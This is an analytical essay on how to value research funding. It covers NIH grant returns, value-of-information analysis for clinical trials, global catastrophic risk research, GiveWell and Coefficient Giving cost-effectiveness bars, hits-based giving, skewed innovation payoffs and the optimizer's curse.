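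This is strong evidence that each further percentage point of growth has taken more research, but it doesn't follow that research has become a worse investment. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions whether constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. After 20 doublings, the next doubling of transistors adds about a million times as many as the first one did. With 18 times as many researchers, each adds about 58,000 times as many transistors as a researcher did during the first doubling. Percentage growth is still probably the better measure of the benefit, because an extra thousand transistors mattered far more in 1971 than they do now, but the size of the decline depends on which measure is used.

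Jones and Summers's benefit-cost ratio depends on the growth rate and on the share of GDP spent on research. If both stay the same, so does the ratio, even as each percentage point of growth requires more researchers, because a 1% gain in national income is worth more dollars in a richer economy. The ratio falls only if growth slows or research takes a larger share of GDP.

Bloom and colleagues compare average research productivity in different years, which shows how progress became harder as knowledge accumulated. They don't measure what would happen if a government hired more researchers this year. New recruits in a sudden expansion may be less able or may repeat each other's work, and an average over all researchers doesn't show how productive the last ones hired were. Evidence on those last hires comes from budget shocks, funding cutoffs, and comparisons of laboratories with different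 amounts of money.

### Output per dollar in NIH laboratories

*The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return* (Wahls, 2018) summarises two studies from inside the NIH, one of which covered scientists funded by its institute for general medical sciences. A scientist's first standard grant, worth $200,000 a year before overheads, led to about five papers on average. A third grant of the same size led to about one more. A scientist with three grants might still have a respectable average number of papers per grant, but the agency's decision about the third grant should depend on how many papers that grant adds.

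The other study covered all NIH-funded scientists and measured output by citations, adjusted for field and date. The marginal return was highest at about $400,000 a year per scientist, including overheads. At $200,000 and at $800,000 it was 25 to 40% as high. Neither a logarithm nor an isoelastic curve can produce this shape, because in both the first dollar is the most productive. Extra money apparently helps most once a laboratory has a minimum number of people and machines.

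Wahls calls $400,000 the "sweet spot" and proposes limits of $200,000 and $800,000 per scientist, which would release about $4.2 billion, enough to give $400,000 each to about 10,500 more people. But the best grant size is larger than the one with the highest marginal return, because enlarging a grant raises its average return as long as the next dollar produces more than the average dollar. Suppose the marginal return starts at zero, rises in straight lines to a third of its peak at $200,000 and to its peak at $400,000, then falls in a straight line to a third of its peak at $800,000. Output per dollar is then highest at about $660,000. That curve is a crude guess between three points, but any curve with a similar rise and fall gives an answer above $400,000.

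Other studies find different peaks or none. According to *Research groups*, an analysis by Jeremy Berg, a former director at the NIH, found that the number of papers per laboratory rose until funding reached about $750,000 a year and then declined. This is a peak in total output, which should come at a higher budget than a peak in the marginal return. The same article reports that most studies find that papers per member either decline as a group grows or are unrelated to its size. *Big Science vs. Little Science* found no plateau in Canada, but the grants it studied were far smaller. It also found that funding explained at most 28% of the differences in impact between researchers.

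All of these studies compare scientists who received different amounts of funding for reasons other than chance. Someone who wins a third grant may do more expensive research than someone with only one. Wahls's estimate that about 80% of the money for third grants is wasted also assumes that a rejected applicant would be as productive as a funded scientist with a first grant. The NIH rejects about three-quarters of applicants each year, so there are plenty to fund, but some of them are probably less productive. Citation counts are also a poor measure of the value to patients.

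The NIH studies are better evidence about how to divide a budget than about how large it should be. Extra money would bring a low return if the agency spent it on third grants for laboratories that already had two, but new laboratories might each produce nearly as much as the existing ones until good applicants became scarce. Returns can therefore fall within each laboratory while staying almost constant for the whole agency.

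### New tools and new fields

A common objection to all these models is that science doesn't have a fixed list of problems. A better microscope makes old problems cheaper to solve, and a discovery can open a field in which all the easy work remains. The models can include both effects, with rather different results.

Suppose a field with logarithmic returns has spent $100 million when a new tool halves the cost of solving every remaining problem. The return on the next dollar doubles immediately. But each dollar now also uses up the easier problems twice as fast, so after another $100 million the marginal return is only a third higher than it would have been without the tool. To keep the marginal return from falling, the field would need a steady supply of such tools.

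If a new field's problems are as numerous and valuable as those of the old field, but it has received only $1 million in total, its marginal return is 100 times as high. This favours moving money to young fields, provided they are developed enough for an extra million to achieve something.

The historical evidence suggests that new tools have slowed the decline in research productivity but not stopped it. Chip designers and plant breeders had far better computers at the end of the period Bloom and colleagues studied than at the beginning, but their research productivity still fell. This evidence is weaker against the idea that new fields can stop the decline, because a study that follows one product for decades leaves out whatever researchers moved on to. The figures for companies and the whole economy include much of that movement, and they fell too. But they are averages over thousands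 of fields, so returns could still be very high in a few new ones.

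## Value-of-information analysis for choosing research

Models of falling returns describe whole fields, but a funder choosing between two studies needs to estimate the value of each one before it is done. Value-of-information analysis does this by comparing the decision people would make now with the decisions they would make after seeing each possible result. If every possible result would lead to the same decision, the study is worth nothing to the person deciding.

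### A treatment that might do harm

Suppose a health service is considering a new treatment. There is a 60% chance that it works, which would be worth £600 per patient, and a 40% chance that it does harm worth £400 per patient. With no further evidence, the service should adopt it, because the expected gain is

0.6 × £600 − 0.4 × £400 = £200

If the service could find out for certain whether the treatment worked, it would adopt it only when it did. The expected gain would then be 0.6 × £600, or £360. The extra £160 is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). It equals the expected cost of deciding now, which is a 40% chance of losing £400.

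Real trials make mistakes. Suppose a trial gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the treatment works.

| Treatment | Trial result | Probability | Decision | Change from adopting without a trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Favourable | 48% | Adopt | 0 |
| Works | Unfavourable | 12% | Reject | −£600 |
| Harms | Favourable | 8% | Adopt | 0 |
| Harms | Unfavourable | 32% | Reject | +£400 |

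The trial prevents an expected £128 of harm but costs £72 in lost benefits, so its expected value of sample information (EVSI) is £56 per patient. A trial that gave the correct result less than about 69% of the time would be worth nothing, because the service should then adopt the treatment even after an unfavourable result.

If 10,000 patients will need the treatment, the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is £1.6 million and this trial is worth £560,000. Subtracting the cost of the trial gives the expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS). If the trial costs £350,000, the net benefit is £210,000. If it costs £700,000, it loses £140,000, even though its cost is less than half the EVPI. A study must therefore cost less than the EVPI to be worth running, but costing less doesn't guarantee that it is.

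Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, rejected significance tests as a basis for choosing treatments. He argued that a health service that wants the best average outcome should choose the treatment with the highest expected benefit, however uncertain it is, and then decide separately whether more evidence is worth buying. In an example where a treatment has a 40% chance of doing harm, many doctors would be reluctant to adopt it and a conventional significance test would not support it, but refusing it until it passed such a test would cost patients an expected £200 each.

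### From two outcomes to a health model

A real treatment has more than two possible outcomes, so analysts use a computer model. In *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review* (2018), Carlson, Kim and colleagues built simple models for trials proposed to SWOG, a publicly funded American network that runs cancer trials. Each simulated patient is in one of three states: alive without having reached the trial's main outcome, alive after reaching it, or dead. They took the rates for existing care from the trial proposal and other data, and gave the effect of the new treatment a range of possible values with a probability for each.

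Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues (2020), in *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions*, set out the general procedure for ISPOR, a professional society for health economists. The analyst draws a random value for every uncertain input, runs the model, records the net benefit of each treatment and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. Then

EVPI = average of the best net benefit in each run − highest average net benefit of any one treatment

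Their small example has three treatments and five runs. Treatment Y has the highest average, 13 units of health, but another treatment is better in three of the five runs. Choosing the best treatment in each run would give an average of 15, so perfect information is worth 2 units per patient. With 100 patients a year for five years and $50,000 per unit, the ceiling on the value of research for the whole population is $47 million after discounting.

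The ceiling depends heavily on the five-year horizon. At the 3% discount rate that this result implies, it would be $10 million if the decision mattered for one year and about $153 million if it mattered for 20. A new drug or a fall in price can make the decision obsolete at any time. Fenwick and colleagues note that published studies often use one year and then 10 to 20 years, with no clear justification.

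The next step is to find which inputs are worth studying. An input can be very uncertain and still not matter. Suppose the expected gain from a treatment is £200 per patient, and its price might be £150 higher or lower than expected. The service would adopt it either way, so learning the price is worth nothing. If the cost of treating side effects is equally uncertain, learning that alone is worth nothing too. But if both costs turn out high, the treatment loses £100 per patient. If each is equally likely to be high or low, learning both is worth £25 per patient. For this reason, Fenwick and colleagues recommend valuing inputs together when a single study would measure all of them.

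*Value of Information Analytical Methods* (Rothery, Strong and colleagues, 2020) gives the calculation for a chosen group of inputs. The analyst fixes those inputs at one random set of values, lets all the others vary, and records the average benefit of the treatment that does best. Repeating this for many sets of values, averaging the recorded benefits and subtracting the expected benefit of today's best choice gives the value of learning that group exactly. An input with little evidence behind it needs a wide range of values, because fixing it at a best guess throughout the analysis amounts to assuming that a study of it would be worthless.

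The analyst values a particular trial by simulating its possible results and working out which treatment each result would favour. Repeating this for trials of different sizes shows which size is the best value for money. The table uses the earlier example of the £600 treatment and its 10,000 patients, with the assumptions that a trial costs £200,000 plus £1,500 per participant and that a trial with 100 participants gives the right answer 80% of the time.

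| Participants | Chance of right answer | Value of trial | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 72.4% | £165,000 | £275,000 | −£110,000 |
| 100 | 80.0% | £560,000 | £350,000 | £210,000 |
| 200 | 88.3% | £992,000 | £500,000 | £492,000 |
| 400 | 95.4% | £1,361,000 | £800,000 | £561,000 |
| 800 | 99.1% | £1,553,000 | £1,400,000 | £153,000 |

The trial with 400 participants is the best of the five. The smallest trial is not worth running, although it is the cheapest.

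These figures ignore the time a trial takes. If 1,000 patients need the treatment each year for ten years and the 100-participant trial takes three years, only 7,000 patients can benefit from the result. The trial's value then falls to £392,000, barely more than its cost. Withholding the treatment during those three years would cost the other 3,000 patients an expected £600,000, so the service should adopt the treatment now and run the trial at the same time. Waiting makes more sense if the service would have to buy expensive equipment that it can't resell, or if patients would refuse to join a trial of a treatment they could get anyway.

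### Pilots with research funders

Two British pilots tested the method on real funding decisions. In *A pilot study on the use of decision theory*, Claxton, Ginnelly and colleagues (2004) worked with the NHS programme that commissions research on treatments. They analysed screening for an eye disease, manual therapy for asthma and for chronic lung disease, and low-dose antibiotics for children with repeated urinary infections. Each analysis took about six weeks of a researcher's time, and the team finished all of them within the programme's normal deadlines.

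The other pilot was for NICE. *Using value of information analysis to prioritise health research* (Claxton and Sculpher, 2006) describes both pilots and shows that the results can also help a funder decide which patients a trial should include and how long to follow them. According to Carlson and colleagues, the committees found the results "interesting and potentially useful" but did not change any decisions because of them.

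The American pilot at SWOG measured the effect on reviewers more closely. Between February 2015 and December 2016, SWOG's executive committee scored nine proposed trials from 1 (best) to 5, then scored them again after seeing an estimate of each trial's value.

| Cancer | Estimated value | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown primary | $16.4 billion | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Breast (276 participants) | $2.4 billion | 2.75 | 2.88 |
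| Bladder | $2.4 billion | 2.75 | 2.50 |
| Pancreatic | $0.73 billion | 2.50 | 2.83 |
| Breast (60 participants) | −$0.03 billion | 2.88 | 3.38 |
| Breast (1,000 participants) | −$0.07 billion | 2.50 | 2.56 |
| Gastric | −$1.1 billion | 2.50 | 3.40 |
| Colorectal (86 participants) | −$1.1 billion | 2.22 | 2.50 |
| Colorectal (102 participants) | −$2.1 billion | 3.00 | 4.00 |

Eight of the nine scores changed, and so did the ranking. The bladder trial rose from joint fifth to joint first, while the gastric trial fell from joint second to seventh. But no decision to approve or reject a trial changed, and the trial with by far the highest estimate kept its poor score of 4.

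It is hard to tell how much the estimates influenced the scores. Average scores worsened by 0.55 points for proposals with negative estimates and by 0.05 for those with positive estimates, which suggests some influence. But with only nine proposals, Carlson and colleagues found no statistically significant link between the estimates and the changes in score. They also had no comparison group that scored the proposals twice without seeing estimates, and reviewers might have scored more harshly the second time anyway.

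The negative estimates are odd, because a decision-maker can always ignore a result, so information should never have negative value. They arose mostly because the new drugs cost more than their health benefits were worth at $150,000 per QALY. The model apparently assumed that doctors would prescribe a drug after a successful trial even if it was poor value. That may be realistic for American health care, but it means the estimates measured the effect of the drug's price as well as the value of the evidence.

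Researchers complained that the method marked down their trials for treatment prices they did not control. Carlson's team added a second estimate that left out treatment costs, and every trial then had a positive value. The team also reported values per patient, because researchers who studied rare cancers objected to a measure that favoured common ones. At the end, 42% of the committee members surveyed supported adding the estimates to the review process, 41% were neutral and 17% were opposed.

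Elsewhere, the method has had more official support than use. The University of York's *Characterising uncertainty and value of information in health care decisions* reports that NICE recommended the method in 2008 and that an American institute was using the method's principles to help allocate $3.8 billion of research money. York wrote this account to show the impact of its own research, so it is weak evidence that the method moved any particular grant to a different project. According to ISPOR's *Value of Information Analysis*, the Dutch National Health Care Institute was the first agency of its kind to make the analysis mandatory.

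Most funders still choose trials without value-of-information analysis. *Approaches to prioritising research for clinical trial networks*, a review covering 2000 to 2020, found that only six of 78 studies of how to prioritise trials relied on quantitative methods such as this one. Some analysts who do use the method don't calculate the value of a specific trial. *Value of information analyses for advanced cell therapies* found no study in its field that had done so, which means none could be used to decide which trial to fund.

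### Decision-makers, options and priors

Carlson and colleagues say the barriers to using the method are mainly cultural. That is probably too generous to the method, because their pilot also ran into difficulties that better training would not remove.

A study achieves its calculated value only if people act on the result. If half of all doctors ignored the trial with 100 participants, its value would fall from £560,000 to £280,000, which is less than the trial costs. The American hormone trial had such a high return partly because so many women acted on its result. A funder who expects doctors to ignore a result might do better spending the money on persuading them to use existing evidence. Claxton and colleagues recommended developing a way to compare these two uses of money.

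The analysis also requires priors, the probabilities assigned before the study, which SWOG's experts had difficulty providing. The next table shows how much the value of the 80%-accurate trial depends on the prior probability that the treatment works.

| Chance that treatment works | EVPI per patient | Value of trial per patient | Value for 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | £240 | £144 | £1,440,000 |
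| 50% | £200 | £100 | £1,000,000 |
| 60% | £160 | £56 | £560,000 |
| 70% | £120 | £12 | £120,000 |
| 80% | £80 | £0 | £0 |

Two experts who put the chance at 50% and 70% would disagree about the trial's value by a factor of more than eight. An expert who is very optimistic about a treatment should see no value in testing it this way, which is a problem because the people who propose a trial are often the most optimistic. Carlson's team tried to reduce this bias by surveying the whole disease committee and telling its members how often earlier trials had succeeded.

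Defenders of the method reply that the alternative also depends on guesses. Minelli and Baio (2015), in *Value of Information*, argue that expert committees usually choose research through discussions that lack transparency and may give special interests too much influence. Readers can see and criticize a written prior, and an analyst can repeat the calculation with a different one. This is a good argument for using the method to compare similar trials, where a funder can check whether the ranking holds under different priors, but a weaker one for trusting the estimated value in pounds of any one trial.

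Errors in the model itself are harder to correct. Rothery and colleagues warn that analysts often ignore uncertainty about a model's structure, which amounts to assuming that the model is perfect. They suggest running several plausible models and weighting the results, though this helps only with alternatives that somebody has thought of.

The same problem is worse for basic research, because nobody can list the decisions it will affect. A 1950 analysis of research into the physics behind lasers could not have included decisions about eye surgery or barcode scanners. The EVPI is an upper limit on the value of research only for the decisions in the model, so a funder who used it to reject basic research would be treating every unforeseen use as worthless. The method offers no good way to fix this. It works best for applied studies late in a project, when the options are known and somebody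 is waiting to choose between them.

### Asteroids, comets and nuclear war

Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, applies the method to global catastrophic risks (GCRs), which are risks of events that could seriously damage or destroy human civilisation. An ordinary analysis would need a monetary value for preventing such an event, and Barrett notes that published estimates range from $10 billion to infinity. He avoids choosing one by comparing measures on how much they reduce the yearly probability of catastrophe per dollar. The value of research is then the most that a funder could pay for it and still get as much risk reduction per dollar as before. Rearranged, his formula is

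value = cost of measure chosen after research × (its cost-effectiveness / cost-effectiveness of measure chosen before − 1)

Barrett's example has two measures, a programme to track and deflect asteroids and a year's supply of food for everyone on Earth. The food could also help people survive a comet impact or a nuclear war. He describes the inputs as notional. For nuclear war, for example, he assumes a yearly probability between zero and 1 in 1,000, with 1 in 10,000 the most likely.

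| | Asteroid programme | Food stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $7.5 billion | $1,800 billion |
| Cut in yearly risk per $1 billion, nuclear war included | 40 in a billion | 100 in a billion |
| Cut in yearly risk per $1 billion, nuclear war excluded | 40 in a billion | 2 in a billion |

Barrett estimates that perfect information would be worth $2 billion if the analysis includes nuclear war and $400 million if it does not. With nuclear war included, the asteroid programme has a 20% chance of being the better choice, so research could easily change the decision. Without it, the food stockpile has only a 0.1% chance of being better.

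The $400 million estimate is therefore very fragile. Barrett ran the model 10,000 times, so the stockpile came out ahead in about ten runs. If he compared the measures within each run, as he seems to have done, the other runs add nothing to the estimate. The ten runs have such a large effect because each involves switching to a programme costing $1.8 trillion. An average advantage of 22% in cost-effectiveness across those ten runs would produce the whole $400 million.

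Barrett also writes that research can have value under his formula even if it doesn't change which measure is best. Under standard theory, such research has no value, because a funder who would have paid for the asteroid programme anyway gets the same protection with or without the research. His claim is reasonable only if the result would change how much the funder spends.

Both estimates depend on somebody being willing to buy the stockpile. If nobody is, the asteroid programme is the only measure left, and research to choose between measures is worth nothing under Barrett's rule. Barrett acknowledges that no single well-funded organisation is responsible for reducing all these risks, and that the budgets belong to many agencies, charities and companies with other goals. He hopes that clear evidence would still persuade some of them to move money.

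He advises that a first analysis cover many risks in little detail, then use the value of information to decide which parts of the model deserve more work. This is a better use of the method than producing the dollar figures, and his own example supports it. The stockpile reduces risk 2.5 times as much per dollar as the asteroid programme when the analysis includes nuclear war, but is about 20 times worse when it doesn't. An analyst who studied only asteroids and comets would therefore probably recommend the wrong measure.

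## Explicit estimates and hits-based giving in grantmaking

Barrett compared two measures, but a foundation may have hundreds of proposals and weak evidence about all of them, so most foundations never attempt an analysis like his. GiveWell chooses programmes largely with explicit models of how much good each does per dollar. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, also funds projects that will probably fail, hoping that a few large successes will make up for the rest. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later ran Open Philanthropy, wrote well-known essays on the dangers of rough estimates and the case for taking risks.

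### GiveWell's models

GiveWell's benchmark is the benefit of giving cash to poor people, counting only what the recipients can then buy. GiveWell (2026) assumes they live on $2.15 a day and counts doubling one person's consumption as one unit of value. On that scale, a dollar of cash is worth about 0.003 units. To compare cash with outcomes such as an averted death, GiveWell uses "moral weights", which it considers subjective but bases partly on surveys. In May 2026 GiveWell required a programme to do at least six times as much good per dollar as the benchmark, down from eight times in November 2025.

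GiveWell calls its models the "single most important input" into its decisions, but also "extremely rough". It uses them mainly to decide whether a programme is cost-effective enough to fund, and relies more on other evidence, such as an organisation's track record, when estimates are close. The estimates can change a lot. For example, GiveWell used to base its benchmark on GiveDirectly, a charity that hands out cash, but recently concluded from new research that GiveDirectly's programme does three to four times as much good as it had thought. Estimates for research, which is much harder to model than cash, could easily be less accurate still.

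### The case for hits

Karnofsky's 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, *Hits-based Giving*, compares two $1 million grants. One will certainly prevent 500 deaths, while the other has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, so a funder who maximises expected value should be indifferent between them.

He gives three reasons to expect many of the best grants to be risky. Philanthropists have had some enormous successes with early-stage work, including the Rockefeller Foundation's crop research before the Green Revolution and Katharine McCormick's funding of the contraceptive pill. Foundations can also wait decades for a result, because they don't have to make a profit or justify themselves to a wide audience. And in venture capital, which is similar to philanthropy in some ways, a few successes make up for many failures.

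The historical argument relies on examples chosen because they succeeded. Karnofsky acknowledges this, but replies that his examples come from a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists. That helps a little, though we still don't know how much those philanthropists spent on failures. The comparison with venture capital is also imperfect. Buzzacchi (2022), in *Combining portfolios of risky research projects within a science of science funding*, points out that riskier research does not obviously have a higher expected return. Investors demand a higher return for bearing risk, but nobody prices research proposals that way, and a proposal may be risky because it is bad.

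The essay's decision rules mostly concern who should decide and what they should know:

- Look for problems that are important, neglected and tractable.
- Ask how much good a project would do if it fully succeeded, and how much harm if it were misguided.
- Learn a field deeply, or find somebody trustworthy who has.
- Let the best-informed person make most of the decisions, since a large committee tends to choose projects that are merely defensible.
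- Support strong leaders with few conditions.
- Find out what other funders are doing. If they would have paid anyway, the grant only speeds things up, and if they refused, they may have had a good reason.

Karnofsky also lists habits that are sensible elsewhere but would rule out many hits. These include insisting on strong evidence or a high chance of success, deferring to experts, avoiding controversy and expecting to justify every grant fully in writing. He still wants funders to know what experts think, and treats it as a bad sign if no expert agrees with the funder. He warns against arrogance, by which he means claiming certainty, jumping to conclusions or breaking ordinary ethical rules for the sake of an idea.

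His position on conflicts of interest is the hardest to accept. He writes that he lives with people who share his interest in effective giving, and that excluding friends' advice or projects would make Open Philanthropy miss some of its best opportunities. His safeguards are to disclose such ties to decision-makers, look for the best counterarguments and consult staff who have no ties. But he expects even an excellent grant to look overconfident and underinformed to outsiders. Since a bad grant looks the same, outsiders have to judge the funder by its results, which may take decades to arrive.

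### The bar at Coefficient Giving

A funder who accepts a 10% chance of success still has to judge how much success would be worth. Coefficient Giving measures this in gifts of $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, and values a year of healthy life at about 100,000 of these units. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* sets a minimum expected return, or bar, of about 2,000 units per dollar, which a grant could meet with a near-certain return of 3,000 or a 10% chance of 30,000. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving announced a cut in the bar to about 1,000 units per dollar, or a year of healthy life for every $100.

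The page's worked example is a $350,000 grant to develop a cheap scanner for lead in paint. For the grant to work, official bodies would have to validate the scanner, regulators in badly affected countries would have to use it, and paint makers would then have to use less lead. Coefficient multiplies its best guesses for these steps and expects the project to reduce the world's lead burden by 0.16%. That is worth about 23,000 years of healthy life, or roughly 6,500 units per dollar. The grant would still clear the old bar if this estimate were three times too high, and the new bar if it were six times too high.

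Multiples from different years are hard to compare. Open Philanthropy used a bar of 100 before 2019 and then raised it to roughly 1,000. At that time, it valued a year of healthy life at $50,000, so a charity that provided one for $50 scored 1,000. The same charity would score 2,000 today.

Coefficient sometimes skips the model for grants that are very small or hard to quantify, and its methods are most developed in global health. It warns that models can undervalue basic research and policy change. The numerical bar is therefore least useful for the speculative grants that hits-based giving is meant to encourage.

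### A few projects supply most of the value

There is good evidence that the payoffs from innovation are very unequal. *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* (Scherer and Harhoff, 2000) examines eight data sets on inventions and new companies, in which the top 10% of cases captured between 48 and 93% of the total value. *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation* (Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies, 2000) gives the details. The last column below converts its estimates for the most valuable cases into a simpler measure.

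| Data set | Cases | Value in top 10% | How much rarer cases become when value rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| German patents | 772 | 88% | 7 times |
| Harvard's licensed patents | 118 | 84% | 5 times |
| Six universities' patent royalties, 1991 | 350 | 93% | 4 times |
| Start-ups, Horsley-Keogh sample | 670 | 59% | 8 times |
| New drugs, 1970s | 98 | 55% | 17 times |
| New drugs, 1980s | 66 | 48% | 23 times |

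If cases worth ten times as much are only seven times rarer, the rare cases contribute more in total than the common ones. If that pattern continues without limit, the average never stabilizes, because larger samples keep including cases big enough to change it. For the average to stabilize, cases worth ten times as much must be more than ten times rarer, and only the drugs are safely above that threshold.

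A high failure rate cannot explain this inequality by itself, so the successes must also differ greatly in size. Only about 27% of the research projects that Mansfield's team studied at 16 companies succeeded technically, reached the market and earned an adequate return. When Scherer and colleagues simulated projects with similar odds and equal potential profits, the top 10% earned only 24% of the total.

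They also calculated the return on investing $1,000 in each of 110 technology companies that went public between 1983 and 1986. By the end of 1995 the shares would have been worth $534,580, which is 6.5% more than the same money invested in the NASDAQ index. Adobe, Concord Computing and Amgen accounted for 39% of the final value, and the other 107 companies together did about a third worse than the index. The initial search had missed Microsoft, and adding it alone raises the advantage over the index from 6.5% to 31%.

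Sornette and Zajdenweber, in *Economic returns of research* (1999), argue that basic research follows a similar pattern, with long unproductive periods and a few discoveries whose returns cover the cost of the rest. If so, an evaluation covering a few decades would be highly unreliable. Their evidence is weak, however, because they had no data on the returns to basic research and used film revenues instead. Film revenues are very uneven, with *Jurassic Park* earning almost 40 times as much in 1993 as the film ranked 100th, but this is little evidence that the returns to research are too.

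The averages may also be more stable than the table suggests. Scherer and colleagues found that the best fit is usually a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of value follows a bell curve, and this distribution has a finite average. That doesn't help much in practice, because a log-normal distribution in which the top 10% hold 88% of the value, as with the German patents, has an average about 20 times its median. A funder would need roughly 10,000 independent projects to get the standard error down to 20% of the average.

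A record of failures is therefore weak evidence about skill when hits are rare. Suppose each grant has a 2% chance of being a hit if the funder is good and a 1% chance if the funder is mediocre. After 50 grants, the good funder has no hits 36% of the time and the mediocre one 61% of the time. If a funder was equally likely to be either one beforehand, having no hits raises the chance that it is the mediocre one to only 62%. Exactly one hit in 50 grants is even weaker evidence, raising the chance that the funder is good from 50% to 55%. But failures are stronger evidence against a claim of a much higher success rate. A funder whose grants each had a 10% chance of success would go 50 grants without a hit only about once in 200 attempts.

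Scherer and Harhoff conclude that governments should not condemn a programme for having many failures. They are right, but the same evidence makes it hard to justify praising a funder for one success.

### Shrinking a large claim

GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), also by Karnofsky, argues that donors should adjust rough estimates towards what they believed beforehand. For example, a restaurant with three reviews averaging five stars is probably worse than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75, because three reviews are weak evidence that a restaurant is exceptional.

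The formula, which Dario Amodei worked out for GiveWell, weights the earlier belief, called the prior, and the new estimate by their precision:

adjusted value = (prior / p² + estimate / e²) / (1/p² + 1/e²)

Here p is the standard deviation of the prior and e is that of the error in the estimate. For cost-effectiveness it makes sense to use a logarithmic scale, where 0 is a typical project, 1 is ten times as good and 2 is a hundred times as good. If p is 0.5, e is 1 and somebody claims that a project is a hundred times better than usual, the adjusted value is

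(0 / 0.25 + 2 / 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.4

Since 10^0.4 is about 2.5, the claimed 100-fold advantage shrinks to 2.5-fold. The table shows how much the answer depends on the two spreads.

| Spread of prior (p) | Adjusted advantage, estimate error 0.5 | Adjusted advantage, estimate error 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.5-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 0.5 | 10-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 1 | 40-fold | 10-fold |

Rough estimates need a much larger discount than people usually apply. In 2010 Will Crouch of the charity evaluator Giving What We Can defended a deworming charity by assuming that it wasted about a quarter of its budget, which raised the cost of a year of healthy life from $3.40 to only $4.60. GiveWell reported in 2011 that errors in the deworming estimate had made the treatment look about 100 times as cost-effective as it was. GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* describes major problems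 in a prominent source of such estimates.

Several independent estimates justify a smaller discount. If four people each made an independent estimate of 100-fold with an error of 1, the adjusted advantage would be 10-fold instead of 2.5-fold. If they had all copied their main assumption from the same paper, the adjusted advantage would stay close to 2.5-fold.

The harder problem is choosing the prior. In a comment on Karnofsky's essay, David Barry assumed that a charity estimated to save a life for $100 was in the top 5%. The typical charity then saves a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95% of charities differ by a factor of 10,000, but for $260 if they differ by a factor of 10.

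The philosopher Toby Ord, who also commented, agreed that donors should adjust their estimates but objected that bell curves don't suit every case. If exceptional projects are more common than a bell curve implies, a large claim should shrink less. The patent data give this some support, because their spread on the logarithmic scale is a little over 1, which would reduce a 100-fold claim to about 12-fold. But much of that spread comes from luck that nobody could have predicted, and including luck in the estimate error would shrink the claim further. For grants chosen in advance, reducing the 100-fold claim to between 2-fold and 12-fold seems reasonable to me in this example, though the range assumes an estimate error of 1.

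### The best of many estimates

Choosing the highest estimate makes the problem worse, even if each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper in *Management Science*. The top-ranked project usually ranks first partly because its value was overestimated, so it tends to fall short of its estimate.

Suppose every project a funder looks at is equally good, and each estimate has an error of 1 on the base-10 logarithmic scale. The highest of three estimates will typically be about 7 times the true value, the highest of ten about 35 times and the highest of 100 about 320 times. A funder who searches more widely will therefore find higher estimates even if no project is better than the others.

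Smith and Winkler also propose adjusting estimates towards a prior, which removes the bias if the prior is right. An easier precaution is to re-evaluate the leading candidates. Buzzacchi describes work by Vilkkumaa and colleagues, who found that re-evaluating a small fraction of projects can significantly raise a portfolio's expected value. In the example with 100 equal projects, a new, independent estimate of the winner would on average show no advantage over the others.

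Funders who rely on judgement have the same problem. Coverage Critic's *The optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) points out that informal comparisons of charities also involve uncertainty, possible bias and a search for the best option. A grantmaker who funds the most exciting of 100 proposals probably overrates it, but has no numerical estimate to adjust downward.

### Models and judgement

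The best argument for explicit models, as for written priors in value-of-information analysis, is that other people can find mistakes in them. GiveWell could trace the errors in the deworming figure because somebody had written the calculation down. A grantmaker's feeling that a project is promising can't be checked this way, and Karnofsky admits that following one's gut "can be an excuse for going with what one wants to believe".

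He argues for using judgement because people know far more than they can put into a formula. An experienced grantmaker may have seen several similar projects fail, or may know that a scientist usually finishes what she starts. Leaving such knowledge out of a model because it is hard to quantify can make the answer less accurate. In the discussion of the essay, Amodei similarly argued that maximising expected value can be the right goal even if calculating it explicitly is usually a poor way to reach it.

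This argument is strongest where the grantmaker has had frequent feedback. Someone who has watched 50 laboratories spend their grants has probably learned which ones publish useful work. No grantmaker has seen that many projects transform a field, so their intuitions about hits have been corrected much less. A written model is useful for judging potential hits, even if its result is unreliable, because it shows which assumption the grant depends on. For the lead scanner, a critic who knows nothing about the grantmaker can still dispute the estimated chance that regulators will use it.

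### Scoring past grants

Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion through over 6,000 grants since 2014. GiveWell estimates that the portion spent on proven health programmes saved more than 100,000 lives. That estimate is only as accurate as the models behind it, but there is no comparable estimate for the speculative grants.

Open Philanthropy's staff have instead forecast what their grants would do and later checked the results. *Open Philanthropy*, a wiki page that collects material from the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarises the outcome as great calibration and accuracy that was better than chance but not very impressive. Good calibration means that events to which the staff gave a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time. If 30% of grants succeeded, a forecaster who gave every grant a 30% chance would be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell good grants from bad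 ones. The review is therefore better evidence that the staff's probabilities were well calibrated than that the staff could predict which grants would succeed.

It also covers only predictions that had already come true or failed. Buzzacchi quotes a warning from Azoulay and colleagues that formal evaluations measure short-term outputs, such as patents and publications, and handle rare transformational results badly. A funder could predict every grantee's publications correctly without knowing which grant, if any, would be a hit.

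Scores for individual grants have similar limits. The same wiki page reports that a project to develop oxfendazole as a deworming drug received 10 out of 10 in a review of the blog's own grants. The team had completed several studies and won another $1.6 million from Open Philanthropy, but the drug was still early in the approval process. The score measures progress, since no patients had benefited yet. The new funding is only modest evidence of quality, because a second funder can make the same mistake as the first.

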